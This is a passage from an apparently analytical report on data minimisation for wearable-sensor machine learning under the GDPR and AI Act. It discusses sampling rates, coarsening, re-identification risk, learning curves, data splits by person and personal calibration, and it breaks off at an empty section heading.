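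A sensor set to a lower rate can give different results from a faster recording thinned out afterwards by discarding readings. Straczkiewicz cites a comparison by Small and colleagues in which a device set to 25 Hz measured 12–13% less overall acceleration than one set to 100 Hz. The difference did not appear when they thinned out the 100 Hz data instead. A developer can use a thinned-out pilot recording to find a promising rate, but should confirm it with the device set to that rate.

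### Lower rates do not reliably hide the wearer

In the location cases, CNIL objected to frequent readings because they revealed where people had been. Movement data may still contain much of its identifying information at a lower sampling rate.

*Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that detects when someone other than the owner is using a phone. In a study of 27 people, it recognised the owner with an F1 score of 0.995 at 20 Hz with two-second windows. At 1 Hz, which produces 95% fewer readings, the score was 0.893. Lengthening the windows to five seconds raised it to 0.952, with only five readings per channel in each window. Distinguishing an owner from other people is easier than identifying one person among thousands, so these scores do not carry over directly to a large dataset.

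In *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* (2024), researchers reduced virtual reality recordings from 30 frames a second to one and still identified every user, although single samples became harder to match. They also identified every user after adding random errors with a standard deviation of two metres. One likely reason is that a headset's position reflects its wearer's height, which can be estimated from a single reading or by averaging many noisy ones.

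Eye movements seem to behave differently. *User Identification with LFI-Based Eye Movement Data* (2025) found that both the sampling rate and the window length strongly affected identification. Because there is no general rule, a developer who wants to present a lower sampling rate as a privacy measure has to test whether it makes identification harder.

Lowering the sampling rate to 1 Hz badly damaged a legitimate task, recognising toothbrushing, in one experiment, but only moderately reduced recognition of a phone's owner in another. The experiments used different sensors and different people, but a low rate can evidently destroy useful information before it destroys identifying information, so it may be a poor safeguard on its own.

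### Coarsening the values

A developer can make each value less exact rather than take fewer readings, a method called coarsening. A band could report a heart rate of 70 to 80 beats per minute instead of 74, or a phone could report that its owner is at home instead of giving coordinates. Coarsening reduces the level of detail, which the EDPB includes in the "amount" of data.

*Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for finding suitable ranges for an existing model. The method trains a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the heart rate above 90?", to imitate the model's predictions. The thresholds in the tree become the boundaries of the ranges. If the only heart rate thresholds are 90 and 120, the model presumably needs only one of three ranges as input, not the exact number.

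They then run the original model on coarsened data, using a typical value to represent each range. If few enough predictions change, they prune the tree, which merges neighbouring ranges. Otherwise, they restore the exact values of one feature at a time, starting with the feature whose coarsening hides the least information relative to the accuracy lost.

In one test, Goldsteen and colleagues used data from a survey about happiness in marriage. They measured disclosure risk on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every record is unique. Coarsening that changed none of the model's predictions lowered the risk only from 0.788 to 0.771. When they allowed 2% of the predictions to change, the risk fell to 0.047. On the proportionate reading of "necessary", the company might be able to keep nearly all the detail.

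The 2% refers to agreement with the original model, which may be wrong. Like the method by Shaowang and colleagues, this one applies only to new data sent to a finished model. Goldsteen and colleagues tested it on tables, not sensor signals. To coarsen a training set, the developer would have to retrain the model on the coarser values and measure its accuracy again.

Coarsening has since worked on phone data. *From Coordinates to Context* (2025), a study of stress recognition, replaced features based on raw GPS data with coarser descriptions. One of its methods cut the success rate of re-identification to between a third and a half of its previous level. The features that identified people best were not the ones the stress model relied on most. Minimisation reduces a model's performance least when the two sets of features differ in this way.

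### Comparing several measures at once

A developer can combine a lower sampling rate, coarser values and fewer channels in many ways, and needs a method for choosing among them. In *Only What's Necessary*, Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026) applied such a method to cameras that detect unusual events. They measured how well one model detected the events in each version of the video, and how well another inferred private attributes such as gender and skin tone. A detection score of 50% is no better than guessing.

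| Version of the video | Detection (CUHK Avenue dataset) | Leakage of private attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.01% | 70.20% |
| Every fifth frame | 77.06% | 68.98% |
| People blurred | 75.60% | 62.35% |
| Every fifth frame, people blurred | 73.93% | 61.35% |
| People masked out | 68.37% | 59.10% |
| Background removed | 50.62% | 68.23% |

Aslam and colleagues first rule out any version if another is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. They drop background removal at this stage because blurring gives better detection and less leakage. The remaining versions are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other version does better than them on one measure without doing worse on another.

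Blurring reduced leakage by almost eight points without discarding any frames, while using only every fifth frame reduced it by just over one point, despite discarding 80% of the images. Aslam and colleagues recommend combining the two, which lowers detection by about nine points on this dataset. A controller might reasonably prefer blurring alone, since skipping frames as well lowers detection by a further 1.67 points and reduces leakage by only one more point.

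Pareto analysis removes the bad options but does not choose among the rest. Aslam and colleagues offer three ways to choose: take the option closest to an ideal result, the one with the best weighted score, or the one with the best detection below a fixed limit on leakage. Shaowang and colleagues instead fix the accuracy and then minimise identifiability. This is closer to Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, which starts from what the purpose requires. A weighted score would allow data that the purpose does not need if accuracy improved enough.

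The leakage and detection figures come from different sets of videos because the surveillance datasets have no labels for private attributes. A wristband developer can avoid this problem by asking pilot volunteers about those attributes, but that means collecting more personal data, possibly including health data, to show that the product needs less.

### When less data does not mean more privacy

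Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, tested whether minimisation protects people. They used several methods to delete as many values as possible from a training set while keeping the model accurate. With records of a bank's customers, they could delete more than 80% of the values while losing 2% in accuracy. They then attacked the remaining data in two ways.

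In a re-identification attack, the attacker has a person's complete record and looks for the best match in the reduced dataset. With images of handwritten digits, the attack still succeeded almost every time against most of the minimisation methods when only about 20% of the data remained. An image has so many pixels that a fifth of them are enough to single it out, and the same may well be true of a long sensor recording.

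In a reconstruction attack, the attacker estimates the deleted values from their relationship to the remaining ones. This risk also stayed significant at the highest levels of deletion. In wristband data, fast and regular acceleration suggests that the wearer is running and so has a high pulse. A company that drops the pulse channel may therefore still be able to estimate some of the deleted data. It can check this in a pilot by training a model to predict the pulse from acceleration.

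Keeping only the most useful features did not adequately reduce re-identification risk on either dataset, because a few of the remaining features could still be unique to one person. Removing people at random did reduce the risk, because people whose records have been deleted cannot be identified from the dataset. For a sensor study, this suggests that recruiting fewer volunteers may protect people more dependably than recording fewer features from each, provided every group of users is still represented.

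Ganesh and colleagues also showed that different minimal datasets can suit the same model. They ran one method five times on the bank data, deleting three quarters of the values each time, and no two results shared more than about a quarter of the values they kept. Finding one small dataset that works therefore does not show that it is the least intrusive. When they added a simple penalty for features with many distinct values, re-identification risk on the digits data fell by more than half for the same loss of accuracy.

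Their attacker is unusually well informed because it holds exact copies of the original records. Someone trying to identify a wristband user would more likely have a recording from another day, which was much harder to match in the walking study. The data were also tables and images, not sensor streams. Still, the virtual reality and phone experiments suggest the same conclusion, as does the small effect of skipping video frames.

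A developer who counts only the volume of data can therefore report a large percentage reduction that is only a small improvement. The table applies this to the wristband, which produces 160 readings a second.

| Change | Fewer readings | What the developer still has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the accelerometer's rate | 30% | Identifiability on another day, and accuracy for fast movements |
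| Drop the pulse channel | 40% | How well acceleration predicts the pulse |
| Report heart rate in ranges | None | Identifiability before and after |
| Record half as many people | 50% | Accuracy for each group of intended users |

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires a company to leave out a channel that its model does not need, even if nobody could identify a person from it, as long as the data as a whole are personal. A signal can also reveal more than identity. If a company already knows who its customers are, the greater danger may be that it infers an illness from their gait, and it would have to test for that separately.

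Identifiability matters most when choosing between two datasets that both meet the target. One might have 60% fewer readings than originally planned but allow a model to recognise 90% of the wearers, while the other has 40% fewer readings and allows it to recognise half. The first is better if only the number of readings counts. The CJEU's test requires the less intrusive means, which is a good argument for the second, but neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies how low identifiability must be.

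## Estimating how many hours of data are enough

After choosing the channels and the sampling rate, a developer has to decide how many hours to record. More recordings usually improve a model, but each extra hour tends to help less than the one before. A learning curve, which plots a model's performance against the amount of training data, shows how fast the benefit shrinks. If a developer can plot the start of the curve from a small pilot and predict the rest, they can estimate how much data is enough without first recording hundreds of people. CNIL expects developers to estimate the quantity of data they need, and a learning curve is one way to do so.

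### A rule for when to stop

*Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian et al., 2021) turns this idea into a method for complying with data minimisation. The method builds on earlier research that found three phases in learning curves. A model performs poorly with very little data, then its error falls steadily as the data grow, and finally the error barely falls at all. Shanmugam and colleagues argue that a company can hardly call further personal data "necessary" in this last phase.

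The middle phase follows a power law, error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*), where *n* is the amount of data. If *b* is 0.3, for example, every doubling of the data cuts the error by 19%, whether the developer goes from one hour to two or from 100 to 200. The method fits a separate power law to each phase, and the developer repeats three steps:

1. Collect a batch of data, such as 2% of what is available.
2. Train the model on subsets of different sizes, measure the error each time on separate validation data, and fit the three-part curve to the results.
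3. Calculate the slope of the curve at the current size, which is how much one more item of data would reduce the error. Stop if the slope is below a threshold, and otherwise return to step 1.

In the tests, a model had to predict people's ratings of films and local businesses. In one test, collection was to stop when another 100,000 business ratings would lower the mean squared error by less than 0.02. The researchers had all the data, so they could calculate that the ideal stopping point was 42% of the available ratings. Their method stopped at 41%. A single power law stopped at 62% because it extended the steep middle phase into the flat last one, so a company relying on it would have collected about 50% more ratings than it needed. Another common type of curve, which adds an exponential decay, stopped too early, at 25%.

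These results need testing before they are applied to a wristband. Ratings are all about equally sensitive, whereas an hour of sleep reveals different things from an hour in the gym. The method also needs validation data that represent the users, and its estimates were less reliable on the smaller datasets, which is a problem for a pilot. The curve describes an average, and for about 20% of the users, predictions became worse as the researchers added data.

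Shanmugam and colleagues also tried requesting the most informative ratings first. This reduced the total number of ratings collected, but a large share of them came from a few users. The equivalent in a sensor study would be to ask the same few volunteers for recordings week after week. The researchers recommend choosing data at random instead.

The company still chooses the threshold and the model. It might set the threshold by surveying users or by picking a value so low that they would not notice the difference. In one experiment, lowering the threshold to a fifth raised the ideal stopping point from 21% of the available ratings to 96%. Shanmugam and colleagues warn that a company acting in bad faith could pick a type of model that needs a lot of personal data.

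### Learning curves for motion sensors

Kruzel and Klein (2026), in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, tested learning curves on six public datasets of motion recordings, totalling 102.75 hours from 142 people. Five are used to train models to recognise activities such as walking or sitting, and the sixth, MobilePos, to identify where a person is carrying a phone.

They cut the accelerometer and gyroscope signals into one-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, and set some windows aside for testing. Then they trained the same neural network from scratch on ten amounts of data, from 35,000 to 350,000 samples. They repeated this with different random selections and averaged the accuracy. Power laws, exponentials and polynomials described the results less well than a logarithm:

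accuracy = *a* log(*n*) + *b*

Here *n* is the number of samples, log is the natural logarithm, and *a* and *b* are constants that differ between datasets. The larger *a* is, the more the model gains from additional data.

To find out how small a pilot could be, Kruzel and Klein fitted the curve to the first two amounts of data, then to the first three, and so on. They compared each early curve with a reference curve. They write that the reference uses nine of the ten amounts, but their figures match a curve through all ten. The "stability point" is the first amount at which the early curve differs on average from the reference by no more than a set percentage. For tasks with several activities, they used tolerances of 5% and 2%.

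The accuracies in this table come from the final curve for each dataset.

| Dataset | People | Hours | Within 2% from | Accuracy at that amount | Accuracy at the largest amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionSense | 24 | 7.25 | Second amount | 80% | 92% |
| UCI HAR | 30 | 1.8 | Third | 85% | 91% |
| REALDISP | 17 | 17 | Fifth | 81% | 84% |
| WISDM | 52 | 32.5 | Sixth | 65% | 68% |
| PAMAP2 | 9 | 41.7 | Ninth | 86% | 87% |
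| MobilePos | 10 | 2.5 | Ninth | 99% | 100% |

For UCI HAR, a small pilot would have been enough to predict the accuracy achieved with more data. The curve fitted to the first three amounts of data gives an accuracy of 92% at the largest amount, and the final curve gives 91%. PAMAP2 was much harder to predict. The curve fitted to its first two amounts reaches an impossible 127%. The fit first met the 5% tolerance after seven amounts, when it still gave 92% instead of 87%. It came within 2% only at the ninth amount, when a developer would already have used 90% of the data in the test.

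Two-way tasks, such as telling movement from rest, were not always easier to predict. With a tolerance of 1%, REALDISP needed two amounts of data, UCI HAR seven and PAMAP2 nine.

A developer running a real pilot also has no reference curve, because that curve depends on data nobody has collected yet. The best substitute is probably to leave the largest pilot amounts out of the fit and check whether the fitted curve predicts them. An early match can still be luck. The WISDM curve was about 1% off after two amounts and 2.2% off after five, and settled only after that.

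Early curves also tended to overestimate how much further recording would help. In all six datasets, the curve through the first two amounts of data was steeper than the final one. Shanmugam and colleagues found the same bias with single power laws. A developer who bases the size of a study on a small pilot should therefore recalculate the curve as recordings come in, and be ready to stop early.

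### Stable does not mean flat

Kruzel and Klein present the stability point as a guide to when more data bring little benefit. Their own figures do not support that use. The final curve for UCI HAR is

accuracy = 4.4 log(*n*) + 34.4

Doubling *n* adds 4.4 × log(2), or about 3 percentage points, anywhere on the curve. The model is wrong about 15% of the time at the stability point and about 9% of the time with the largest amount of data. For MotionSense, the error falls from 20% to 8% after the stability point. The stability point is where a developer can predict the rest of the curve, and so decide whether the remaining gains justify collecting more data.

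A logarithm also has no maximum, although Kruzel and Klein describe accuracy as levelling off. The UCI HAR curve would pass 100% accuracy at about 3 million samples, roughly nine times the largest amount tested. The formula may fit the measured range, but it cannot show where the gains end.

Kruzel and Klein's results also support the warning that some models need more data than others. When they replaced their network with a simpler one, the final curve for UCI HAR became 3 log(*n*) + 52. By these formulas, the simpler network reaches 85% with about 60,000 samples, while the original needs about 100,000. A company with a target of 85% could therefore use about 40% less data by choosing the simpler network. At 90%, the two networks need almost the same amount.

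### What is a sample?

Using these figures to plan a study requires converting samples into hours, but the paper is unclear about what a sample is. It describes samples as windows, yet it tested up to 350,000 of them, more than any one of its datasets contains. With two half-overlapping windows starting every second, UCI HAR's 1.8 hours (6,480 seconds) yield about 13,000 windows, and PAMAP2, the longest dataset, yields about 300,000.

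The samples could instead be single readings. At 50 Hz, UCI HAR has 324,000 readings, just below the top of the range. The 105,000 samples at its stability point would then be 35 minutes of recording, or just over a minute per person, compared with more than 14 hours if they were windows.

Counting readings also distorts comparisons between datasets, because their sampling rates differ. Collecting 350,000 readings takes 4.9 hours in WISDM, at 20 Hz, but only 29 minutes in MobilePos, at 200 Hz. In PAMAP2 it takes 58 minutes out of 41.7 hours, so the curve that was hard to predict may cover only the beginning of the data.

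The number of windows shows how much data was recorded only if the developer also states their length and overlap. Starting a window every quarter of a second instead of every half-second doubles the number of windows from the same recording. A company that wants to justify the quantity of data to a regulator should give it in hours and number of people.

Kruzel and Klein drew their samples at random from each dataset, so even the smallest could include readings from everyone. They also describe dividing windows, rather than people, between training and testing. Their curves can therefore help estimate how much to record from a given group, but not how well the model will work for a new user or how many people to recruit, which requires a separate curve.

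### More hours or more people?

*Scaling laws in wearable human activity recognition* (Hoddes, Bijamov and colleagues, 2025) directly compares using fewer people with using less data from each person. The researchers had about 1,600 hours of phone recordings from 60 people, and took either all the recordings from some of the people or a random share of the recordings from everyone. They trained a model on these recordings, without labels, to fill in hidden parts, then tested how well it recognised activities in other datasets.

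The error in filling the gaps followed a power law both when the data grew by adding people and when everyone was already included and only recordings were added. The exponent was about three times as large for adding people, so doubling the data lowered the error by about 3%, compared with about 1% for adding only recordings. Recognition on the other datasets also kept improving as the data grew.

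For a developer who can collect a fixed number of hours, these results favour recording many people briefly over recording a few at length. The curves for one of the study's five data splits show an error about 8% lower with 100 hours drawn from everyone than with 100 hours from a few people. As with the mood watch, spreading the hours this way exposes more people, though less of each person's life.

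In an earlier study, *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models*, Narayanswamy, Liu and colleagues at Google (2024) found instead that, with the same total number of hours, fewer people with more hours each gave similar results. They still recommend increasing both the number of people and the hours per person. Hoddes and colleagues say the findings may differ because the Google model used summaries of each minute rather than raw signals. A fall detector needs raw signals, so the study of phone recordings is closer to the task, but 60 people is a small sample for a general rule.

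### Models trained on millions of hours

Google's LSM is one of several foundation models for wearable sensors that were trained on far more data than anyone would expect to need from a pilot. Such models learn general patterns from unlabelled recordings so that developers can later adapt them to particular tasks. If they kept improving without limit as data was added, a company could always argue that it needed more.

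LSM was trained on data from about 165,000 Fitbit and Pixel watch users who had agreed to its use for developing health and wellness products. The researchers hid 80% of each five-hour recording and trained the model to fill in the hidden part. They then adapted the model to detect whether someone was exercising and to distinguish between eight activities, such as running and swimming.

| Hours of training data | Error in filling gaps | Exercise detected correctly | Activity recognised correctly |
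|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.67 | 68.3% | 51.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.38 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| 500,000 | 0.22 | 84.9% | 68.8% |
| 3.8 million | 0.19 | 87.5% | 64.2% |
| 6.6 million | 0.19 | 90.3% | 68.5% |
| 40 million | 0.19 | – | – |

The gains in filling gaps in the sensor data levelled off before 10 million hours. Activity recognition had stopped improving by 500,000 hours, while exercise detection was still improving at 6.6 million. On these figures, a company that only wanted to tell running from swimming could not justify using the last 6 million hours, but one that wanted to detect whether someone was exercising might be able to.

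All the recordings added between 6.6 million and 40 million hours came from about 79,000 people already in the dataset, so the lack of improvement shows only that more hours from these people did not help. Narayanswamy and colleagues also suspected that their five-hour recordings were too short and not varied enough.

Another explanation, from Hoddes and colleagues, is that earlier activity recognition research plateaued because its models were too small to benefit from more data. This explanation does not fit LSM well, because a version three times as large performed slightly worse.

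The performance of Google's next model, SensorFM, did not level off as the amount of training data increased. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained it on datasets ranging from 2 million hours (5,000 people) to 2 billion hours (5 million people). They tested it on 35 health-related tasks and concluded that their method had "yet to saturate". The largest SensorFM is about the same size as the version of LSM that levelled off, so model size cannot explain the difference. SensorFM was trained on day-long recordings from 30 times as many people as LSM.

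For most of these results, the researchers enlarged the model a thousandfold as they increased the data, so the improvement does not show how much the data alone contributed. On 6 of 30 tasks, SensorFM did no better than simple models that used only demographic details. On some others, including insulin resistance, it may do better only at the largest scale. A company that planned to record 5 million people for such a task would have to explain why it could not get nearly the same result less intrusively by asking each user a few questions.

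Apple's researchers have used recordings from the Apple Heart and Movement Study, whose participants gave informed consent. *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023) used about 400,000 hours of heart and pulse signals from 141,000 people, but Hoddes and colleagues note that the paper did not establish how performance grows with scale. *RelCon* (2024) used one day of motion data from each of 87,376 people, which is close to the approach of recording many people briefly. Google's researchers put the total for *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) at 2.5 billion hours, in the form of hourly values.

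An hour of data contains far more readings in some of these projects than in others. LSM received 26 values per minute, or 1,560 an hour, whereas three axes of raw acceleration at 100 Hz produce more than a million readings an hour. LSM's 40 million hours therefore contain about as many numbers as 58,000 hours of raw acceleration, though they cover far more of people's lives.

Other recent work confirms that the number of hours needed depends on the task. In *Inertia-1*, Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) assembled 18.2 million hours of motion data from more than 115,000 people. They scored models from 0 to 100, where 50 is no better than guessing. When models first learned from unlabelled recordings, the best score rose by 4 points on average for recognising activities and by almost 20 points for predicting diseases. The researchers conclude that basic activity recognition is closer to its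 limit. Disease prediction still improved with more people and with more data from each person.

*OpenMHC* (2026) found that training LSM-2, another Google model, on fewer people or coarser data lowered its overall performance, but that simple methods were hard to outperform for some conditions. The table includes the studies that tested how the amount of data affects performance.

| Study | Most data used | Did the gains level off? |
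|---|---|---|
| Hoddes and colleagues | About 1,600 hours, 60 people | No |
| LSM | 40 million hours, 165,000 people | Yes, but later for some tasks than others |
| Xu and colleagues | 18.2 million hours, 115,000 people | Nearly, for activities; no, for diseases |
| SensorFM | 2 billion hours, 5 million people | No, when the model grew too |

For most developers, the large models are more useful as a starting point than as an example to follow. With only 20 labelled examples of each activity, an adapted LSM recognised 51% of activities correctly, compared with 18.5% for a model trained from scratch. Xu and colleagues have published their code, and *Inertia-1* draws partly on a public US health survey. A developer who adapts an existing model may therefore need far fewer hours from new volunteers, and should draw the learning curve for both the adapted model and one trained from scratch. Adapting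 a model reduces the amount of new data collected but not the total, which includes the recordings used to train the original model.

### Which accuracy does the purpose require?

A developer whose curve predicts new results well could use it to decide when to stop collecting data. One possible rule is to fix a target accuracy and stop on reaching it, which suits a strict reading of "necessary". The other, proposed by Shanmugam and colleagues, is to stop when more data would add too little, which is closer to the proportionate reading. The curve for UCI HAR illustrates both rules, assuming its samples are single readings at 50 Hz.

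| Target accuracy | Readings needed | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32,000 | 11 minutes |
| 85% | 99,000 | 33 minutes |
| 90% | 308,000 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 95% (beyond the tested range) | 958,000 | 5 hours 19 minutes |

Each additional 5 points requires about three times as much recording, and each additional point requires about a quarter more. Under the second rule, the developer might stop when another hour would add less than one point, which is after 4.4 hours. With a threshold of a tenth of a point, the developer would record for 44 hours, even though the curve would pass 100% after 17. The choice of threshold therefore affects the amount of data collected as much as the choice of a target does, and its effect is harder to predict.

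Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Falls are so rare that a wristband that never raised an alarm would be right in almost every time window. A developer of a fall detector would need to plot the share of falls detected and the false alarms separately against hours of data, and the two curves may well flatten at different points.

A good target depends on what happens when the model is wrong. If a fitness tracker confuses cycling with running, its user can correct the entry, so 85% might be enough. If a system decides whether to call for help, a much higher figure is easier to defend, even if the last few percentage points require most of the recordings.

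Researchers often judge whether they have enough data by whether their model outperforms existing ones. *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data* (2026) describes a model for skin conductance, which changes with sweating. After training it on between 5% and 75% of the data, the researchers concluded that they needed the full dataset to outperform existing approaches. That is a sensible research goal, but it is a weak justification for using the full dataset under Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, because a product can serve its purpose without being the best on the market. The justification would be stronger if existing products were not good enough for their users.

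Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR sets a performance target. On the UCI HAR curve, a company that chooses a target of 90% instead of 85% will record for three times as long, and it could support either choice with the same pilot and the same calculation. The company chooses the target first, and a regulator or court that disagreed would have to explain why a lower one was enough for the purpose.

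## Whose data is needed: new users, personal models and bias checks

A target of 90% accuracy is incomplete until the company says whose recordings it will test the model on. A wristband can recognise the movements of its 50 volunteers almost perfectly and still work badly for the people who buy it, because people walk and sit down differently. The company can recruit more volunteers, or it can ask each buyer for a little data and fit the model to that person. It also has to check whether the model fails particular groups, such as people with darker skin or a walking disability, which may require special category data.

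### Why more hours cannot replace more people

Suppose a company wants to estimate how accurate its model will be for future users. It tests the model on *n* volunteers and records *m* hours from each. If the volunteers are a random sample of those users and the hours are independent of each other, the typical error of the estimate is

√(*B*²/*n* + *W*²/(*n* × *m*))

*B* is how much the model's accuracy varies between people, and *W* is how much it varies between hours of one person's life. Extra hours reduce only the second term. The table uses assumed values of 10 percentage points for *B* and 20 for *W*.

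| Volunteers | Hours each | Total hours | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 7.1 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.2 points |

The 100 hours from 100 people give a more reliable estimate than the 1,000 hours from ten. With ten people, the error stays above 3.1 points no matter how long they wear the band.

The phone recordings of Hoddes and colleagues suggest that training has a similar limit, because further hours of recording mostly add more examples of the same ten ways of walking.

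A developer can find out how many people are enough by plotting accuracy on unseen people against the number of people in the training data. *Human Activity Recognition Based on Electrocardiogram Data Only* (2025) did this with heart signals from up to 37 people per activity, and accuracy was still rising at 37 people. One model's accuracy stayed between 34% and 37% with up to 30% of the people (about 11), so a developer who stopped there because the curve looked flat might have stopped too early.

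### How a random split hides the gap

Such a curve is useful only if the developer splits the data by person, so that nobody appears in both the training and test sets. Many researchers have instead set aside windows at random, which puts the same people, and often the same stretches of signal, in both sets. If each window is *L* seconds long and a new one starts every *s* seconds, neighbouring windows share (*L* − *s*)/*L* of their signal. For example, ten-second windows that start every two seconds share 80%.

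Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023), in *Too Good To Be True*, trained the same models under both kinds of split on three datasets. Pebrianto (2026), in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, did the same with one neural network on two other datasets. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Data | Signal shared by neighbouring windows | Random split | Split by person |
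|---|---|---|---|
| Motion sensors in a home | 97% | 0.952 | 0.566 (split by date) |
| PAMAP2, 9 people | 80% | 0.920 | 0.857 |
| MHEALTH, 10 people | 50% | 0.980 | 0.858 |
| UCI HAR, 30 people | 50% | 0.967 | 0.935 |
| KU-HAR, 89 people | None | 0.894 | 0.801 |

The KU-HAR windows share no readings, yet the random split raised the score by nine points. The gain must come from the same people appearing on both sides of the split, often in the same recording. The error also does not consistently increase with the overlap between windows, since it was larger for MHEALTH than for PAMAP2, although Tello and colleagues tested each on only two people. A developer therefore cannot correct a random-split result by subtracting a fixed amount. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for activity recognition on small devices, reports an average drop of ten percentage points.

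Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, treat the result of a random split as an upper bound and want researchers to report the overlap between training and test data with it. They used magnetic readings from phones to locate people in mines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random split overstated performance by 0.14 for a new phone and by 0.41 for a new person. It also ranked the input channels differently from the harder tests, so a developer who relies on it to compare channels could drop the wrong one.

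A random split distorts the estimate of how much data a product needs. Extra hours from the same people look useful because each new window gives some test window a closer match, while new people look unnecessary because the score is already high. Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019), in *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, compared random splits with splits by person, using data from 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises. Overlapping windows raised the scores of the two best models by about 10% under a random split, but brought no gain under a split by person. The two weaker models scored about the same under either split, perhaps because they were less able to memorise individual windows.

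The distortion can also favour channels that identify the wearer. If one volunteer supplied most of the cycling, a model that recognises the volunteer will seem to recognise cycling. The risk is greatest in health tasks, where every recording from a person has the same label. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), a model that detected Parkinson's disease from voice recordings scored 0.892 when the same person's recordings could be in both the training and test data, and 0.693 when they could not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so keeping each person's recordings together removed about half of the model's apparent skill.

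Tello and colleagues list 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that combined sliding windows with random splits. A company that cites a published accuracy figure to justify the size of its own dataset should check how the researchers split their data.

Splitting the data by person requires a code that links each recording to its volunteer. A developer who deletes these codes early to protect privacy can no longer reliably test how well the model works on new people. The codes also have to be accurate, because a person with two codes can end up in both the training and the test data. *IMU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for wrist sensors, found one such participant. Every model recognised that person's movements best, with an accuracy of 0.88 to 1.00, compared with 0.38 to 0.88 for the other five people in the test. Developers who adapt a public model also have to check its training data, because their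 test volunteers may already be in it.

With few volunteers, a fixed test group keeps scarce data out of training and makes the result depend on who is in the group. Leave-one-subject-out testing avoids this by training on everyone except one person, testing on that person and repeating the process for each volunteer. It makes fuller use of a small panel's data, which also suits data minimisation.

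### Four drivers and one wristband

Some researchers conclude that a single model for everyone is the wrong goal. In *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026) recorded four men supervising a partly automated Toyota Prius on public highways. Each wore a wristband that measured pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. A co-pilot took the drivers through 16 scenarios, including looking away from the road and taking their hands off the wheel. The researchers assigned each 30-second window to one of four levels of awareness, turned its signals into images and classified the images with a neural network. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

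| Training data | Tested on | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver | The same driver | 92.68% | 87.52–96.52% |
| Three drivers | One of the three | About 85% | 81.88–91.36% |
| Three drivers | The fourth driver | About 54% | 45.23–57.55% |
| One driver | Another driver | About 52% | 40.62–63.52% |

Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues infer that driver monitoring needs personal models. The 92.68% figure is probably too high, however, because most of the signal in the test data was also in the training data. A new window started every three seconds, so neighbouring windows shared 90% of their signal, and the researchers randomly assigned 70% of each driver's windows to training. A typical test window overlapped with 18 others, nine before it and nine after, and the chance that none of them was in the training data is less than one in a billion.

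The overlap does not affect the 54%, because the model was not trained on the fourth driver's data. But it was trained on only three men, so the result does not show how a model trained on 300 drivers would perform. The 39-point gap therefore reflects the lenient test and the very small number of drivers as well as the real benefit of a personal model.

The results also do not show how much data a personal model needs. Accuracy was highest for the driver with the shortest recording (about 38 minutes) and lowest for the driver with the longest (about an hour and three quarters). Each man took part in a single intensive session, so the study did not test whether a personal model still works on another day.

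Testing a personal model on the person whose data trained it is legitimate in itself. *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026), on a ring that estimates blood pressure, argues that whether a split between training and test data is misleading depends on what the researchers claim. A company selling a personal driver monitor claims that the monitor will work for the same driver tomorrow, so the company should train the model on one day's drive and test it on another day's. Without such a test, it would exaggerate the need to record every customer.

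### A broad panel or a little data from everyone

A company can compare the two designs by the total data it would hold:

hours held = volunteers × hours each + users × calibration hours each

Calibration data is data from one user that is used to fit the model to them. For example, a model trained on a broad panel of 300 volunteers, recorded for ten hours each, might work for new users without calibration. A base model trained on 50 such volunteers might reach the same accuracy once each user adds ten minutes of data.

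| Number of users | Broad panel | Small base model plus calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 hours | 667 hours |
| 15,000 | 3,000 hours | 3,000 hours |
| 100,000 | 3,000 hours | 17,167 hours |

The personal design needs less data for a specialist product and far more for a mass-market one. With three minutes of calibration instead of ten, the two designs would need the same amount of data at 50,000 users. If the calibration data never left the user's device, the company would hold only the 500 hours from its volunteers, however many users the product has.

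Total hours of data don't fully measure intrusion. Ten minutes of walking and sitting on request reveal less about someone than ten hours of daily life, but personal models require data from every customer. Customers are also less free to refuse than volunteers, because the product may work badly without calibration.

Some products cannot rely on calibration for their main task. For example, it would be dangerous to ask an 80-year-old to fall over to set up a fall detector. The user could record walking, sitting down and getting into bed, which might reduce false alarms, but the base model would have to be trained on data from other people's falls. If the detector is a high-risk system, the data used for the base model must still be sufficiently representative.

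A company may also need calibration data from only some of its users. *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition* (2026) tested body-worn motion sensors for recognising work tasks and found that a minority of participants accounted for most of the errors on new people. For the four participants with the worst results, average accuracy rose from 68.4% to 85.2% after the researchers added 30% of each person's own data, recorded at different times from the test data, to the training set. By the CJEU's reasoning about night trains, the company should ask for calibration data only where the base model performs badly. It could offer calibration to users who keep correcting the device.

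### How many minutes of calibration are enough

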